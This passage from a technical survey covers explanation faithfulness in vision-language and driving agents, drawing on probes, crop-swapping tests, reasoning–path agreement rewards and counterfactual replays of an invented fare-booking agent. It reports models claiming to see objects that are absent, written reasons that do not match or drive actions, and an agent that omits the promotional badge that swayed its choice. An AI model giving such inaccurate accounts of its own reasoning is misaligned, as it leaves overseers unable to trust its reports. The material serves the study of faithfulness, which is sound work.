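Recent studies have mostly looked inside the models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) trained probes on the models' activations and identified the grounding, the link between the instruction and the scene, with over 99% success. It concludes that the fault lies later, in the part of the model that produces the action. If so, a heat map could be centred on the correct cup while the arm moves towards another, and the map would not show the fault.

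*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines that later part in two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It uses attribution and activation patching (swapping internal activations between runs to see which ones change the output) to find where the models process changes in an instruction's wording. According to the paper, no earlier study had done this systematically. It also cites work by Grant and colleagues on five models, which found that averaging activations across tokens destroys information the action needs, even when the average seems to preserve the original activations well, so a simple summary of a robot model's internals can omit important information. There is little evidence yet on whether these analyses can be turned into a picture that helps the person beside the robot.

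### Images the agent makes while reasoning

Some agents produce pictures as they work. A model asked about a large photograph may crop and enlarge part of it and look at the result before answering. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) logs each such zoom with the source image, the coordinates and the margin around them, so anyone can recreate the crop. In one of its examples, the agent zooms in repeatedly near a bus, and the commentary calls the tightest crop the evidence for the answer. The log establishes only that the agent requested the crop, which is not enough to treat it as a visual explanation.

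Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether the answers depend on the crops. For two models that zoom, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner, they replaced the crops with ones from the wrong part of the photograph. In a separate test, they left the crops alone and put mistakes into the written reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs.

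| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 points | −13.09 points |
| PixelReasoner | −1.64 points | −8.20 points |

Neither change in the middle column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore their own crops. Their design may exaggerate how much, because they swapped the crops but kept the text fixed. In a run with several zooms, that text can include what the model wrote after seeing the original crop. If it had already written that the sign was red, a wrong crop would come too late to affect its answer.

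A later experiment avoids this problem. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced only the first crop and read what the model wrote next. Half of the replacements contained the object in question.

| Model | Denied seeing an object that was in the crop | Claimed to see an object that was not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
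| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTWI, Zhao and colleagues' own model | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes almost always answered that the object was visible, whatever input it received, while CodeV almost always answered that it was not, even though its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right place. A correct crop is therefore weak evidence that the model used what the crop showed.

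The first three models zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but zooming improved their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes's training to see how this behavior develops. Over the course of training, accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V*, and false reports of seeing the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. Their explanation is that many training questions don't require zooming, so a model can be rewarded even when it ignores the crop. FaithTWI was trained on questions where a correct crop improved the current model's answers, and was also rewarded for answering directly when zooming was unnecessary. Its low error rates support the explanation, but they could come from the choice of questions, the extra reward, or both. On crops it chose itself, it still reported seeing missing objects 18.2% of the time.

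Liu and colleagues tried a different remedy, rewarding crops that contain enough information to answer the question and as little else as possible. GPT-4o could then answer correctly from the crops alone in 75.9% of cases, compared with 41.0% for PixelReasoner. A similar check makes sense for crops in explanations, which should be left out if a person can't find the stated reason in them.

Models that draw new images may depend on them much more. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) covers visual puzzles such as mazes and rotating blocks. One trained model, which writes text and draws intermediate pictures before drawing a final picture, scored 0.638 out of 1. Removing the intermediate text lowered the score to 0.533, while removing the intermediate pictures lowered it to 0.099 and covering them with noise lowered it to 0.190.

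A likely reason for the difference is that a crop repeats part of a photograph the model already has, while a half-solved maze adds new information. But the size of the drop may be misleading, because the model had learned to continue from clear pictures, and a missing or noisy one could disrupt it for reasons that have little to do with the maze. A fairer test would substitute a clear picture of a different valid route and check whether the final answer follows that route.

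If a screen agent zooms in on fare C before clicking, the caption can safely read "The agent enlarged this area before clicking." To claim that the agent clicked because of what it saw there, you would need to replay the run with a different crop and have the agent regenerate all its later text.

### Recognising a misleading heat map

In the fare example, the badge and the arrival time are in the same row, so a coarse map will colour both. Greydanus and colleagues' blur has a standard deviation of one-sixteenth of the frame's width. On a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide, that would be 80 pixels, so a blur centred on the badge would still have about three-quarters of its full strength at an arrival time 60 pixels away. A single smooth patch covering several items is the sign of this problem. The remedy is to hide whole elements, using their outlines from the page's code, starting with the badge,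 then the arrival time, then both.

A dark area on a heat map can mislead too. Hiding an arrival time in the screenshot may have no effect, because the fare agent can still read the time in the page text. Anyone making a heat map for such an agent should hide the information in both places, or state in the caption that the map covers only the image.

Other maps accurately show where a model attended but don't explain why it acted as it did. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes models that attend to the relevant part of an image and then write something that contradicts it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the map centres on the correct "follow" button, but the model never clicks. A quick way to detect this problem is to write down two rival explanations and the map each one predicts. For example, "It read the badge and preferred C" and "It read the badge and ignored it" could both produce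 a bright badge, so the map can't be used to tell which is right.

The Amidar score illustrates a map that barely changes when the behaviour does. To check for this, a developer can compare maps from runs in which the agent clicked B with maps from runs in which it clicked C. (Another check, randomising the model's weights, tests whether the map depends on the model at all.) If the maps look alike, the likely reason is that the agent has to read both rows whichever fare it picks. It then helps to map the preference for C over B rather than the click itself. For each region r, the score is

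D(r) = log [p(C) / p(B)] − log [p(C | r hidden) / p(B | r hidden)]

Hiding a region that the agent needs only for reading the page lowers both probabilities by a similar factor, so that region scores near zero. A region that favours C gets a positive score, and one that favours B gets a negative score.

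## Joining the parts and checking that they agree

A written account, a marked screenshot and a heat map look like one explanation once they share a page, even if the sentence gives the arrival time as the reason for the click and the heat map is brightest over the badge. To catch this, a developer can compare the parts claim by claim:

1. Split the text into claims that could be true or false on their own. "C was the earliest refundable fare under $400" makes three: C is refundable, C costs less than $400, and no other qualifying fare arrives earlier. Putting "because" in front adds a fourth, about what caused the click.
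2. Link each claim to an entry in the record, to a moment in the run and, if it concerns something visible, to a region of the image.
3. Mark every claim that has no link, and every highlighted region that no claim mentions.
4. Correct whatever the record can settle, and show the reader the conflicts it can't.

Linking is easiest on a web page, because the page's code contains the outline of each element, and it takes far more work in video. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) locates the objects that driving models mention in their reasoning. Its software extracts a phrase such as "the stopped truck", checks that it names a single physical object, finds the object in the first frame where it is visible, and follows its outline through the later frames. The software repeats this for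 each camera, and people correct the outlines. For one model, 157 objects needed 1,332 outlines.

A claim such as "the path is clear" has no object to outline, so it should link to everything the agent checked. The claim that no qualifying fare arrives before C should link to all three rows of the page.

Linking each claim in an explanation to a moment in the recording exposes reasons that cite events from after the decision. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model that writes its reasoning before planning a path, criticises older datasets whose annotators saw the whole clip and sometimes made this mistake. NVIDIA had its annotators list possible causes from the two seconds before a decision before writing the reason. If nothing in those two seconds supported the decision, they had to mark it "unobserved" instead of supplying a likely cause.

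A highlighted region that no claim mentions is not always an omission. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible things in a driving scene into three groups. At a junction, the green light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant because they would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car with no bearing on the drive is a distractor. It makes sense for a driving model to monitor the pedestrian, so a highlight there needs a note at most. A highlight on the parked car is more suspicious. So is one on the fare page's badge, because nothing in the user's request gives the agent a reason to use it.

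### The joined explanation for the fare agent

Suppose the fare agent's draft reads "I clicked C because it was the earliest refundable fare under $400", and a gradient heat map of the screenshot is bright over both the badge and C's arrival time.

| Claim or region | Image region | Moment | Entry in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent clicked C | C's row | The click | Tool call with coordinates | Linked |
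| C is refundable | "Yes" in C's row | Page load | Page text, screenshot | Linked |
| C costs less than $400 | C's price | Page load | Page text, screenshot | Linked |
| No other qualifying fare arrives earlier | All three rows | Page load | Page text, screenshot | Linked |
| The agent clicked C for these reasons | None | Between page load and click | The agent's own message | No independent link |
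| The badge (highlighted) | The badge | Page load | Screenshot only | No claim mentions it |

The reader could then see the screenshot with four numbered boxes and this text:

> The agent clicked fare C (box 1), which costs $390, is refundable and arrives at 11:15. You asked for a refundable fare under $400 with the earliest arrival. Fare B (box 2) also met your conditions but arrives at 12:40. Fare A (box 3) arrives at 10:05 but is not refundable. The agent wrote that it chose C because it was the earliest refundable fare under $400. The page also marked C as "Recommended" (box 4, dashed), which the agent did not mention. A heat map suggests that the badge may have influenced the click. We have not tested whether the agent would have clicked C without it.

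The fourth box has a dashed outline because it rests on a heat map, while the other three mark facts on the page.

If the draft had given C's price as $365, the system would need to correct the text to match the record. Some conflicts are within the record. If the page text listed C at $390 and the screenshot showed $410, the agent received both prices, and the explanation should report both.

### An experiment with clashing explanations

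There is little evidence on how people react when the parts of an explanation don't fit together. The most direct comes from *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, in which Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024) showed 74 people videos of a Pepper robot failing at three household tasks: turning off a light whose switch was behind a chair, turning on a TV with a remote partly covered by a book, and setting a table with a plate that was not where the robot expected it.

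After each video, participants received an explanation with a spoken sentence, a picture of what the robot had detected, and a written list of its planned steps up to the failure. The researchers wrote three versions of each. For the TV task they were:

| Version | Speech | Picture and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | It could not find the remote | No remote detected, and the plan stops at picking it up |
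| Contradiction | It could not find the TV | The picture has a box around the TV |
| Dissociation | It could not find the remote | The picture can neither confirm nor refute this |

Each participant saw all three versions, one per task. By these definitions, the fare agent's sentence and heat map are closer to a dissociation than a contradiction, because the stated reason can still be true when the badge is bright on the heat map.

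The paper describes the task as predicting why the robot failed, but it reports no prediction accuracy. Its results are people's "yes", "no" or "maybe" answers to questions about the explanation. The version of the explanation made no detectable difference to whether people thought something had gone wrong (p = 0.33). It was associated with whether they found the information sufficient and whether they believed it was correct (p < 0.001 for both). On a scale from 0 to 1, the strengths of these associations were 0.28 and 0.27, respectively. Pramanick and colleagues report that contradictions contributed most to the result on correctness.

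That last finding is doubtful. It relies on a table of adjusted residuals, which measure how far each count departs from what chance would produce. The squares of these residuals should add up to at least the test's χ² value of 30.75, but the squares of the published residuals add up to only 6.7, and a χ² that small would not be statistically significant. The test also treats each person's three answers as if they came from three people. Pramanick and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and it does not show whether a contradiction leads people to misunderstand what the robot did.

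### Agreement by construction

If a developer generates the text from the heat map, the two will always agree, because the text will mention whatever the map highlights. If a coarse map highlights all of row C, the text might say that the agent clicked C for its arrival time, which would match the map even if the badge had caused the click. The reader would treat the map and the text as separate evidence, although the text was derived from the map.

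Research on self-driving cars has dealt with this problem for longer than research on screen agents. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built a controller that divides each dashcam image into 240 cells and gives each cell i an attention weight αᶜᵢ. It uses the weighted image features, together with the car's speed and course, to predict acceleration and change of direction. A second network writes a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". The researchers tried three ways of relating the two:

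- With strong alignment, the writing network receives the controller's own weighted features.
- With weak alignment, it has its own weights αʲᵢ, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's.
- With no alignment, it can attend to anything in the image.

The penalty for weak alignment, apart from a constant factor, is

Σᵢ αᶜᵢ log(αᶜᵢ / αʲᵢ)

added up over all frames. It is zero when the two maps are identical. With only two cells, controller weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and writing weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.19.

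The writing network learned from BDD-X, a dataset that Kim and colleagues made from 77 hours of video of people driving. Annotators imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote what the driver did and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are an observer's justifications. The same is true of the reasons in Park and colleagues' datasets.

Judges then rated the generated reasons for 250 clips. At least two of three judges accepted 66.0% of the reasons with weak alignment, 64.0% with none and 62.4% with strong alignment. The best and worst versions differ by only nine clips, which could easily be chance, so guaranteeing agreement with the controller's map did not make the reasons noticeably more plausible. Alignment did help in some cases, such as a clip in which the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The aligned versions wrote that the car in front was moving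 slowly, while the unaligned version wrote that the car was turning right.

Even so, the map that the aligned versions had to match did not reliably show what caused the controller's actions. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), an earlier paper by Kim and Canny, tested whether each bright patch affected the controller. According to the survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), more than half did not. The 2018 model did not filter out these patches, so it could tie a sentence to a region that had no effect on the driving. The map also covered only the image, so it could not show that the controller had slowed down because of its speed reading.

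### Training a driving model to do what it writes

Newer driving models write their reasoning before planning a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, the type described earlier for robots. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to write a short "Chain of Causation", such as a decision to move right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans about six seconds of driving.

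NVIDIA trains the model so that its planned path and written reasoning agree. Software converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The model receives a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't identify a decision in the text. A language model provides a separate reward by grading the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text. The results below come from a small version of the model.

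| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement with the path | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| + reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| + rewards for good reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| + rewards for good reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

The second row shows a risk of training an agent to write better explanations. The grader is not given the planned path, so the text scored higher even as it matched the driving less closely.

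The improvement in the third row is real but narrow, because the rule compares manoeuvres and not the reasons for them. If the car slows down for a red light and the text gives a pedestrian as the reason, the model still gets the full reward. Training on the measure also makes the score less informative, as with the screen agent's heat maps. In addition, the path doesn't have to depend on the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of an Alpamayo model that plans the path has access to the images, the car's recent motion and the prompt as well as the written reasoning.

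### Whether the written reasoning changes the path

In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a driving model with different information removed. They scored the plans over three seconds, and higher scores are better. The open-loop test compares the model's path with a recorded drive. In the closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the model's path.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
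|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, and text data on the car's motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same, without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| With reasoning and images, but without the text data | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| First version, with the written decision swapped for an incompatible one | 92.39 | 92.17 |

Song and colleagues found that a driving model without images of the road planned as well as one with them. They also mirrored the car's recent motion, turning a leftward drift into a rightward one. In every case they inspected, the planned path then went the other way, but the written reasoning still supported the original turn. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

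This is strong evidence about these models on this test, but most cars continue what they were already doing over three seconds, so reasoning can add little. A planning score can also stay the same when the path changes.

Manalu and colleagues measured the change in the path itself. They edited a model's own reasoning, had it plan again from the same images, and subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase produced. They also checked whether the original path ended on the side that the original text had named. These are the results for three models on 349 real driving events:

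| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten to a different one | Decision taken from another scene | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (examples only) | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (with reinforcement learning) | <0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA did what it wrote 89% of the time, but its path depended more on whether there was any text than on the text's meaning. This is probably because it also receives a driving instruction, which can shape the text and the path separately. Alpamayo-1.5's path, by contrast, responded most to the text's meaning but matched the stated direction no more often than chance. This can happen if the text mainly affects speed. A high score on either agreement or influence is therefore little evidence of a high score on the other.

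The side where the path ends may reflect a bend in the road rather than the stated decision, because many of the Alpamayo models' statements concern a small nudge around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its lane. The study also compares each change with the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 m. Rewriting the decision had about a fifth of that effect. Such a small effect is not necessarily a fault in the driving, since a car that can see a pedestrian should not accelerate just because a sentence tells it to. But the stated decision is a faulty explanation if someone presents it as the cause of the car's path.

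In another test, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase the object named in the text, then ran the models again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the descriptions were based at least partly on the images. However, the new path still did not always follow the new text.

Chembu and colleagues reported a similar gap. Across 13 models, they found no statistical relationship between a model's accuracy on questions about causes in a scene and its accuracy in planning paths for altered scenes. With so few models, though, they could have detected only a strong relationship.

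### What to show when the parts disagree

| Response | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the text from the record | The text misstates a price, a time or an action | Hides the agent's mistake, unless the original stays in the log |
| Show both parts and name the conflict | The stated reason and the heat map point to different causes | Takes the reader's attention, and may cast doubt on a correct action |
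| Leave out the heat map | The map fails a basic check, such as covering several items at once | Removes a possible warning |
| Report the action without a reason | The text describes a different action from the one taken | Leaves the question "why" unanswered |
| Pause and ask a person | The next step is a payment or something else that is hard to undo | Causes delays and false alarms |
| Rewrite the text until it matches | Never | Removes the sign of a problem and leaves the problem |

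The last response is tempting because it takes little effort and produces the tidiest result. A developer may get it unintentionally by asking a language model to "make the explanation consistent". If the system stores the original parts before any rewriting, an auditor can at least find the conflict later.

For the fare agent, describing the conflict takes two or three sentences, which the user has time to read before paying $390. Replaying the task without the badge could replace those sentences with a finding about the badge's effect, but it would require more runs.

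A passenger in a moving car can't check a heat map against a sentence. Alpamayo-R1 produces its text and path in about a tenth of a second, and even the best version in NVIDIA's test failed the agreement check 15% of the time. If the car announced every mismatch, passengers would soon learn to ignore the announcements. It could instead announce only what it is doing, such as "slowing down", and store the mismatch for engineers. If a mismatch affects safety, such as when the text is "stop" but the path continues through a crossing, the car's safety system needs to respond before anyone explains the mismatch.

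## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

The fare agent's explanation doesn't establish whether the agent would have clicked C without the badge. Even if the text and pictures agree, both could point to the same wrong cause. Finding out requires changing the page or the agent and observing what the agent does.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that such tests should measure how faithful an explanation is, because no explanation will be perfectly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so there will always be some input where the two differ. Researchers had been using such counterexamples to declare methods unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg propose finding out instead for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. For example, an account of how the fare agent chooses might be accurate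 on pages with three fares but not on pages with thirty.

They also recommend against having people judge faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. How well people perform with an explanation doesn't measure its faithfulness either. In their invented example, a heat map marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these maps because the sensible-looking ones come with correct answers, even though none of the maps would show how the model reached its answer.

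According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests rest on one or more of three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Each part of an input contributes independently of the others.

They don't endorse all of these assumptions, and agents make them harder to defend. On the example page, an agent that compares fares and an agent that follows badges both click C, but for different reasons. When the user asks the agent to skip promoted fares, the instruction and the badge affect its choice only in combination.

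### Removing or keeping the highlighted parts

A heat map or a set of highlighted words implies that some parts of the input mattered more than the rest. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, check this by deletion. Let x be the whole input, r the highlighted part, x∖r everything else, and m the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then

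comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because hiding the parts the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because showing only those parts should leave its confidence nearly unchanged. Suppose the fare agent clicks C with probability 0.9 on the full page, 0.3 with the highlighted part hidden, and 0.8 with everything else hidden. Comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1, which is a good result for the highlighting.

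Neither number means much alone. The table shows what happens when two causes produce an action and the explanation names only one of them.

| How the two causes combine | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ |

When either of two causes is enough to produce the agent's behavior, an explanation that names only one will score perfectly on sufficiency but near zero on comprehensiveness. That combination is a sign that the explanation has left out a second cause.

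For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also run the test with random scores. These are their figures for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative:

| Scoring method | Agreement with words people marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
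| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods, so the most plausible highlighting was not the most faithful. On another of the datasets, LIME came first on all three measures, so this result doesn't always hold. LIME has an advantage in this test because it also calculates its scores by deleting words. Deleting random words already gives a comprehensiveness of 0.058, which is the baseline for judging the other scores.

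*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends both measures to written explanations of answers about images. Written explanations don't mark the parts of the input they refer to, so someone first has to identify them, and a mistake in that step will make the explanation look unfaithful.

### Retraining after deletion

Deletion produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. If a model fails on a photograph full of blank pixels, the reason may be the missing information or the strange picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate these with a procedure called remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

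1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top-scoring fraction t of each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images, and repeat the training five times.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on intact images.

The score is the accuracy lost:

D(t) = accuracy(intact images) − accuracy(images without their top fraction t)

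Deleting the inputs that a good explanation method ranks as most important should reduce accuracy more than deleting inputs at random. Hooker and colleagues found that blanking 90% of the pixels at random cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a model retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the model, rather than from lost information.

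They also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the useless features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and only the four useful ones were left to remove.

On real photographs, three widely used gradient methods did no better than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over such copies, did far better. But ROAR tests a new model, which can learn to use information that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

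Another weakness concerns the shape of the deleted area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps before running the test. (This is a different Song from the one in the driving study.) Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the model. In symbols,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where X is the image, A the original map, Ã the blurred map, Z the model and explanation method, and I the amount that one variable reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Some of the improvements were small, but the direction is hard to dismiss.

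This is probably because a solid block hides more of an object than scattered pixels do. Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels from a dataset of bird photographs and retrained the model. Its accuracy was 71% when they removed pixels at random and 28% when they removed a random rectangle of the same area. Neither deletion used information about the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' lead may also come from the shape of what they remove.

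Few developers could use ROAR on an agent built on a commercial language model, because it requires the training data and many rounds of training. Editing a web page is easier. A page with the badge moved to a different fare is still an ordinary page, so the agent can read it without retraining.

### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replace a trained image classifier's weights θ with random weights θ′, starting at the output layer and working down. At each stage they compare the heat maps E before and after:

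similarity = ρ(E(x; θ), E(x; θ′))

Here ρ is rank correlation, and they also use other measures of image similarity. A high value means the map barely depends on what the model learned. In a related test, they train a model on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compare its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

Simple gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the model was randomised. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without using any model. Judging maps by eye was also misleading in other cases. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after randomisation, although the correlation between the signed scores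 before and after had dropped to about zero.

Later work cast doubt on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes on purpose-built tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make gradients noisier, which could change a map for reasons unrelated to what the model had learned. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

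To test an explanation method, a developer can take one agent that compares fares and one that follows badges, have both click C, and generate an explanation for each. If the explanations are the same, the method is describing the page and not the agent. Swapping agents makes more sense than randomizing an agent's weights, because an agent with random weights would probably not produce a run at all.

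### Planting a known cause

In most tests, nobody knows the correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can get around this by choosing in advance what the model's output should depend on. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses images that contain more than one object and trains models on labels that depend on only one of them. Both gradient methods marked the object that determined the label, even though one of them had failed the original weight test. Greydanus and colleagues applied the same principle when they added hint pixels to Atari games.

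A copy of the fare agent trained to click any badge, as suggested earlier, would provide such a test. The developer also needs a copy without the habit, because a method that always blames the badge would otherwise score perfectly. The developer then reports two rates:

hit rate = runs where the method names the planted cause / runs with the planted cause

false-alarm rate = runs where the method names it / runs without it

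Mehta's experiment shows why both are necessary, since telling models to report hints also made them report hints that didn't exist.

The developer should confirm by replay that the agent learned the planted habit, since training may have taught it something slightly different, such as clicking anything coloured. A planted cause is also likely to be simpler than a natural one, so a method that finds an obvious planted badge may still miss subtler causes. If a method misses the badge, it shouldn't be trusted on subtler causes either.

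### Replaying the fare agent's choice

Counterfactual replay tests the agent itself on inputs it could encounter in actual use. Here, the developer restarts the agent from just before it reads the page and applies any change in the arrival times to both the page text and the screenshot.

In this invented example, a developer runs 20 replays in each of four conditions, and every click is on either B or C.

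| Page | Clicks on C | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shown | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.76–0.99 |
| Badge moved to B | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.52 |
| Arrival times of B and C swapped | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.89 |
| Both changes | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.24 |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which behaves sensibly when a share is close to 0 or 1. For a share p from n replays,

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

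The badge, which the agent never mentioned, clearly affects the agent's choice. Moving it lowered the share of clicks on C from 0.95 to 0.30, and the two intervals are far apart. Swapping the arrival times lowered the share only to 0.75. Those intervals overlap, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). So we can't tell from the 20 replays with swapped times whether the agent's stated reason influenced its choice.

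The replays show that wanting the earliest refundable fare under $400 wasn't the agent's whole reason. After the swap, B arrives first and costs less, so an agent with only that goal would click B, but this agent clicked C in 15 of 20 replays.

The fourth condition makes it possible to divide the credit. Write v for the share of clicks on C, and take the page with both changes as the starting point. Putting the badge back on C adds 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 if the arrival times are still swapped, and 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 if they are already back. The badge's Shapley share is the average of the two:

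φ(badge) = ½ (0.70 + 0.65) = 0.675

φ(arrival time) = ½ [ (0.30 − 0.05) + (0.95 − 0.75) ] = ½ (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.225

The shares add up to 0.90, the whole difference between 0.95 and 0.05. The interaction is

0.95 − 0.30 − 0.75 + 0.05 = −0.05

This is close to zero, so the effects of the badge and the arrival time seem to add up with little interaction. The estimate is very rough, though, with an interval from about −0.36 to 0.26.

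Each Shapley share uses all 80 replays, so it is more precise than a comparison of two conditions. Its standard error is half the square root of the sum of the p(1 − p)/n values, or 0.078 here. The approximate intervals are 0.52 to 0.83 for the badge and 0.07 to 0.38 for the arrival time. Together, the replays suggest that the arrival time had some effect and that the badge had more.

These numbers depend on which edit is made. Moving the badge from C to B should have a larger effect than deleting it, because C loses the badge and B gains it. The replays leave other possible causes untested, including price and refundability, which the agent also gave as reasons.

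### Testing several modalities

Agarwal gives formulas for the three criteria for multimodal explanations named in an earlier section. Let f(x) be the model's output for input x, x₋ₘ that input with modality m replaced by something neutral, such as a blank image, and Eₘ the explanation for modality m.

**Modality influence** compares the change in the output with the change in the explanation:

Δfₘ = |f(x) − f(x₋ₘ)| and ΔEₘ = |Eₘ(x) − Eₘ(x₋ₘ)|

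Agarwal requires ΔEₘ ≥ αₘΔfₘ − βₘ, where αₘ is positive and βₘ is zero or more. If blanking the X-ray changes the diagnosis, the explanation of the X-ray has to change as well. The abstract instead describes how removing one modality changes the explanation for another. The formula also sets no maximum, so a heat map that changes a lot when the X-ray has no influence still passes, although Agarwal's text says it should not. An upper limit on ΔEₘ would fix this.

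**Synergistic faithfulness** applies sufficiency and comprehensiveness to one modality at a time. Keeping only the highlighted parts of the screenshot, with the page text intact, should leave the output nearly unchanged. Removing those parts should change it by at least a set amount. The test never edits two modalities together, so it doesn't measure synergy despite its name. It also fails when both modalities contain the same information, as they do for the arrival times. An explanation that names an arrival time could fail the removal test in each modality even if the time was a real cause, because the other modality still shows it.

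**Unified stability** limits how far an explanation may move when the input changes slightly. For a small change η in modality m, the explanation for modality n has to satisfy

‖Eₙ(x with η added to m) − Eₙ(x)‖ ≤ L ‖η‖

with L a constant. Another version applies to changes that preserve meaning, such as synonyms. An explanation that never changes passes both perfectly. And some small changes should alter an explanation a great deal. If C's price rises from $399 to $401, a few pixels change, but C no longer meets the user's limit.

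The criteria are more useful for suggesting experiments than for deciding whether an explanation passes. For the fare agent, the developer could swap the arrival times in the screenshot only, in the text only, and in both. Swapping them in only one source gives the agent contradictory times, so the result shows which source it follows when the two conflict. The agent may use the sources differently when they agree.

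Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have measured how much models rely on each modality. Their MM-SHAP method (2023) adds up the sizes of the Shapley scores in each modality:

image share = Σ |φᵢ| over image parts / Σ |φᵢ| over all parts

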